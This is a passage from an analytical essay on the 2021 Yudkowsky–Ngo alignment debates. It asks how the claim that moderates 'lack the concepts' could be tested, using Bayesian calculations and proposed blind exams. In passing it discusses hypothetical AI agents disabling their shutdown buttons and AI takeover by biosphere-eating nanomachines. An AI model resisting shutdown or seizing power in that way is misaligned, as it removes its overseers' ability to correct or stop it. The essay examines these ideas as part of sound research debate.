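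Begby's best case for the opposite view assumes that you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. Smith warns you that Jones will contradict him. Without the warning, you might have taken Jones seriously, since he seems sincere. Butzer answers that you should still count Jones's disagreement against Smith's claim, at least a little, but from the moment Smith tells you about it rather than when Jones speaks. Butzer ends his paper with a similar warning, telling readers that any defence Begby offers will fail.

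For most purposes, Yudkowsky and Christiano are like the two professors. A reader who already trusts Yudkowsky much more than Christiano can consistently discount what Christiano says, but the justification comes from that trust. However, Butzer deals only with warnings that contrary opinions exist, while Yudkowsky also gave a reason to think less of the people who hold them. That reason can count against them if there is independent evidence for it. When Ngo asked how a planning system could be non-consequentialist, Yudkowsky could point to the question as a sign of confusion, which is better evidence than a general warning that critics tend to be confused.

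### The two suspicious replies

When Ngo complained about abstractions, Yudkowsky answered that this is what it could "feel like from the inside to not get an abstraction". This is the most suspicious line in the logs because, taken as a rebuttal, it would work against any criticism of any abstraction, including a correct one. But Yudkowsky did say "could", and at the next session they discussed the complaint for about forty minutes and he conceded part of it.

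On the morning of 8 September, Soares had suggested a sensible rule: now that they had named the problem, they should argue about AI anyway and point out instances of the problem as they came up. Ngo and Yudkowsky both agreed. You can suspect that someone has missed a concept without shielding your own view from refutation, as long as you also answer what they said.

The comparison with perpetual motion is more worrying because it covers proposals that nobody has made yet. Someone who had found an alignment design that works would at first look to Yudkowsky like another perpetual motion inventor, because they too would have a complicated proposal and wouldn't accept that it was wrong.

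Yudkowsky took some of Ngo's suggestions more seriously than a physicist would take a perpetual motion machine. He called the planner that considers only hypothetical problems a coherent idea, and he said he would have switched to theorem-proving if it were enough to save the world.

Soares was even more open. In the third session, in the second log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said that more could be said for the view that Yudkowsky was simply wrong about where the arguments on consequentialism apply. He offered to try making that case himself because nobody had yet made it to his satisfaction. A pessimist wouldn't have volunteered to argue for this view if he thought only confused people could hold it.

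### When a physicist is entitled to say it

An inventor shows a physicist an engine that runs between a heat source at 600 kelvin and a cold sink at 300 kelvin, and claims that it turns 70% of the heat into work. The second law of thermodynamics limits any engine running between those temperatures to an efficiency of 1 − 300/600, or 50%. The inventor complains that the physicist is relying too heavily on one abstraction. She replies, correctly, that this is how it feels not to understand the second law.

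So the reply can be legitimate. The physicist is in a better position than Yudkowsky mainly because she can test whether the inventor understands thermodynamics without asking about his engine. She can give him ordinary exam problems about fridges and steam turbines, and a colleague who has never heard of the engine can mark them. If he fails, she has evidence for her diagnosis that doesn't depend on his disagreeing with her.

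If the inventor passes the exam, the physicist has to stop saying that he doesn't understand the theory. She still doesn't have to accept the engine, because she can measure the heat going in and the work coming out. The US patent office doesn't normally ask for models, but it can demand one from an applicant who claims perpetual motion. The physicist never needs to diagnose the inventor to win the argument. It also helps her case that nearly everyone who passes the exam agrees with her, including many people who would love to get rich from perpetual motion.

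Yudkowsky can't ask for a working model because, if he is right, the demonstration would kill everyone. This makes his theory about AI hard to test but not immune to refutation, and it would be unfair to blame him for the difficulty. The people who seem to have learned the most about his concepts also disagree with each other about the odds. But he could still have an exam, and he and Ngo agreed on the principle of one on the first day, when they were talking about machines.

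Ngo had suggested that an AI might have only a shallow understanding of how to cause things to happen in the world. Yudkowsky asked what "shallow" meant. They settled on a system that has memorised a great many patterns from its training data and fails when you give it an example slightly outside them. For instance, a language model might be able to multiply 27 by 18 but not find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. (Yudkowsky admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown these two abilities to be closer together than this suggests.)

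The same test would work on researchers. Pessimists could describe systems that the moderates haven't seen before and ask where the consequentialism is in each, or which proposed shutdown mechanism fails and why. The pessimists would write down their own answers first. A marker would then compare both groups' answers without knowing who wrote them or how likely each person thought catastrophe was.

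The exam would need questions whose answers don't assume the conclusion. Both sides can agree that an agent with a fixed utility function gains by disabling its shutdown button under certain payoffs. If the only answer marked correct is that language models will therefore disable theirs and kill us, the exam measures agreement, and moderates will fail it however well they understand the argument.

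### Updating before you understand

The last premise of the diagnosis is that moderates should become more pessimistic now, before they have grasped the concepts. This depends on the sound rule that you should correct today for a change of mind you can already expect. Yudkowsky complained on 14 September that people are amazed when an AI breakthrough makes advanced AI seem closer, although they could have foreseen that breakthroughs would happen and have this effect. These people are making a mistake they could correct without studying anything.

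But those people can see for themselves which way the evidence would shift their views. Yudkowsky, too, skips the homework only when he can see how it would change his. Ngo couldn't see how it would change his own views and had to take Yudkowsky's word for it.

Say you put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Yudkowsky tells you that anyone who understands the concepts ends up at 95%. Write *t* for your probability that he is right about where understanding would take you, and assume that otherwise you would stay at 20%. Your estimate should then be:

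0.95*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*)

This comes to 27.5% if you give him a 10% chance of being right, and 87.5% if you give him 90%. The difference comes entirely from how far you trust him, because you haven't learned anything about AI in either case. The premise can therefore be valid as testimony, like a doctor's advice to a patient who will never study medicine, but it isn't an argument about AI and gives someone who already doubts the speaker's judgement no extra reason to believe him.

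The rule applies only to changes of mind that you expect to come from good evidence or good reasoning. You may be certain that six pints of beer would convince you that you're a good dancer, but that is no reason to believe it while you're sober. If a few years in Berkeley among people who are sure of doom would make you sure of it too, you still have to ask how much of that change would come from learning the concepts and how much from being around people who believe it.

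Rival testimony is also a problem. Alex Turner had an unpublished theory that made him more optimistic, and he too found it hard to explain. If Yudkowsky can ask for belief in advance, so can Turner, and a listener who believed both would have two incompatible estimates. Butzer's professors left the person who consulted them in the same position. To choose between the two theories, you would have to compare the two men's records or find out how people changed their minds after really learning each theory. There is too little evidence from teaching Yudkowsky's concepts to justify a value of *t* anywhere near 90%, though a reader who has found him right about many other things could reasonably go above 10%.

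### Other explanations for the disagreement

Two informed people might keep disagreeing for reasons other than a missing concept. After the long argument about advance predictions on 14 September, Soares suggested that it might contain a "decently sized meta-crux", an underlying disagreement about which observations justify which conclusions. This could explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated on disaster and Ngo's weren't.

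Yudkowsky didn't object to this description, but he didn't want to pursue it. He said most effective altruists are bad at explicit reasoning about knowledge, and he expected to have more luck talking people out of specific errors than out of "the infinite pit of humble ignorance". Ngo said he also opposed humble ignorance, though less strongly. A reader of the first log similarly observed that Yudkowsky seems to have a theory about almost everything important, while other people are more comfortable without one, partly because they are worse at theorising.

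If different standards explain the stalled disagreement, the two groups should also disagree about subjects unrelated to AI. You could show them a dozen elegant theories from economics or archaeology, each with little data behind it, and see whether the pessimists trust them more. You would also expect Ngo to become much more worried if expected utility theory made a surprising prediction about minds that came true, even if he did no homework in the meantime. The inferential distance diagnosis gives you no reason to expect either result.

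The two sides also made different assumptions about how events will unfold. Near the end of the third session, Ngo said that the disagreement seemed to depend "to a surprising extent" on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelming. Yudkowsky had just explained that he expects little economic warning because he thinks laws and bureaucracy hold back the economy much more than a lack of technology does. In his view, people already know how to build cheap houses and design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that could do these things wouldn't add much. It would have a large effect only where it could get around the rules, for example by building nanomachines that eat the biosphere. He could even imagine economic output falling by 5% because language models had automated lawsuits and environmental objections.

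Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but didn't think it was severe enough to cause a sudden takeoff. Rohin Shah read the log a week later and called Yudkowsky's argument a fair point. It made him expect somewhat fewer AI systems in everyday use before dangerous ones appear, although he wasn't sure how much this should change his estimate of the probability of doom. The argument that moved him was about building permits and vaccine approval, and he didn't need a deeper grasp of consequentialism to follow it.

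Yudkowsky and Ngo differed in a similar way about governments. Yudkowsky thought the best anyone could hope for was cooperation like that between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, which included a direct line between their leaders. He doubted today's governments could set up such a line if it didn't already exist. Ngo asked whether this limit would still apply after a century's worth of change in ten years, with people ten times richer. Soares thought Ngo was picturing governments after a decade like that and a couple of frightening accidents, while Yudkowsky was picturing them in the very near future.

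You could separate these assumptions from the concepts by asking conditional questions. Suppose both sides put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if takeoff is sudden and governments do nothing useful, and at 10% otherwise. A moderate who thinks the bad conditions are 25% likely gets 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%. A pessimist who thinks they are 95% likely gets 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. The two agree about how dangerous AI would be in each situation and differ only on how likely the bad conditions are, so teaching the moderate about coherence wouldn't close the gap.

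A pessimist could answer that the expectation of a sudden takeoff comes from the concepts, because someone who sees what different abilities have in common will expect an AI to acquire many of them together. This answer is reasonable, and it means that the explanations can overlap, but it doesn't apply very well to building permits.

The format and conditions of the chat were also partly to blame. The first session ended at 11:30 p.m. Ngo's time, and in the second he retracted a message and apologised for a muddled question, saying he was getting tired. Yudkowsky was on a 600-calorie diet and ate his first food of the day during the break. They often had two or three questions open at once and answered them out of order.

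Ngo said on 14 September that they were getting less and less out of the format. Yudkowsky thought this might just be because nobody was stopping digressions into abstractions. Ngo wasn't so sure, because he thought some of the abstractions were important to the discussion. After the session, Yudkowsky said he was a little surprised by how poorly he had stuck to concrete details himself.

If the format were the main problem, people would agree much more after exchanging careful drafts. Soares and Karnofsky exchanged such drafts and agreed on a description of their disagreement, but they did not resolve it. So the format probably explains much of the confusion in the logs but little of the difference in the odds.

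Incentives and status could influence both sides. Yudkowsky suggested that people misread MIRI because it is comfortable to see its members as obsessed weirdos. He more or less applied this to himself, adding that it can also be flattering to believe that the other person is stuck on a minor point, and that this doesn't make the belief true. Many people in alignment have jobs and funding that make sense only if current research has some chance of working, while MIRI's reputation depends on its having seen a problem that others missed. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, mentioned that he was avoiding geopolitics partly because public claims about it were more sensitive. Yudkowsky also had reason not to say everything he thought, since he believed that anyone with good ideas about how to build AGI should keep quiet about them.

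If incentives matter a lot, people's estimates should change when they change employers, and they should give different answers in private. An anonymous survey repeated over several years could check both. But the incentive explanation can be protected from refutation as easily as the diagnosis can, because its defenders can dismiss an objection from anyone who has a job as a product of incentives. Begby points out that you can deflect an objection after hearing it by saying, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?"

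### What a good paraphrase should do to the odds

Probability makes it easier to see when a defender of the diagnosis has gone too far. For one moderate, we might start with even odds between the diagnosis and a rival explanation, such as different standards for trusting theories. The figures below are illustrative.

After a long conversation, the moderate still disagrees. This was 90% likely if he lacks the concepts and 90% likely if the rival explanation is correct, so the probability of the diagnosis is now:

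(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

A failed conversation should not make pessimists any surer that moderates are missing something, or moderates any surer that they aren't.

Now the moderate paraphrases the pessimists' argument accurately, the pessimists accept the paraphrase, and he still disagrees. Someone who lacked the concepts would be less likely to manage this. If the probability is 0.2 under the diagnosis and 0.8 under the rival, the calculation is:

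(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The probability that the diagnosis is correct has fallen from 50% to 20%. Any other result, such as a garbled paraphrase, would have raised it to 80%, because the probability of getting some other result is 0.8 if the diagnosis is correct and 0.2 if it isn't.

Suppose a defender of the diagnosis says that the paraphrase isn't evidence against it, since anyone can learn to repeat an argument. That would mean the moderate was just as likely to paraphrase the argument without the concepts as with them, so both probabilities of success are 0.8 and the probability of the diagnosis returns to 50%. But then both probabilities of failure are 0.2, and a failure wouldn't have been evidence for the diagnosis either. The defender can't dismiss Ngo's accurate summaries and still count Ngo's question about non-consequentialist planners as evidence of confusion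 without reasoning like the court in Spee's example.

A more moderate version of his reply has merit. Feynman's students could repeat a rule that they couldn't apply, so someone without the concepts might still have a 50% chance of producing a good paraphrase. With 0.5 in place of 0.2, the probability of the diagnosis falls only to 38%. The test is then weaker but still informative, and the defender should be able to name a stronger one. For example, if there were only a 10% chance that someone who lacks the concepts would handle an unfamiliar problem correctly and still disagree, compared with 70% under the rival explanation, this result would lower the probability of the diagnosis from 50% to 12.5%.

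People can argue about all of these numbers, but they must do it before the test. A defender who raises the first probability only after the moderate has succeeded could protect any claim this way.

### What would count against the diagnosis

Several possible observations would make the diagnosis less likely, and none of them requires anyone to build a dangerous AI:

- Moderates solve new problems about consequentialism, coherence and corrigibility as well as pessimists do, according to markers who don't know whose answers they are reading, and their estimates stay where they were.
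- Moderates answer questions as if they were pessimists, and real pessimists can't pick them out.
- People complete a set of exercises that Yudkowsky has approved, get them right, and become no more pessimistic than similar people who spent the time on something else.
- Moderates accept the pessimists' assumptions about takeoff and governments for the sake of argument, and then give nearly the same odds as the pessimists.
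- Someone whom Yudkowsky has already credited with the concepts comes to think that alignment is much easier than he does, and he doesn't respond by withdrawing the credit.
- Moderates change their estimates a great deal because of news about AI companies or politics, while their answers to the exercises stay the same.

The diagnosis has had a partial, informal test. Ngo and Shah produced summaries that needed correcting but were mostly sound, and Ngo became more worried because of governments. These results count against the diagnosis, though less than they would if the pessimists had said beforehand how good a summary had to be.

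Evidence could also support the diagnosis. If moderates kept failing the exercises, then learned to solve them and became much more pessimistic before anyone told them what to conclude, neither the chat format nor their salaries would easily explain it. Scott Alexander's discovery of his own mistake was a small step toward such evidence, but he didn't say how it affected his estimate.

The main obstacle to testing the diagnosis is that nobody has written the exercises. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he didn't know which ones to set, and until somebody does, moderates can't be tested on them. On 8 September, Soares asked Ngo for something simpler. He wanted Ngo to write down how he had understood Yudkowsky's views before the conversations and how he understood them now, so that people could see what had changed. The document Ngo shared later that month was about his own views instead.
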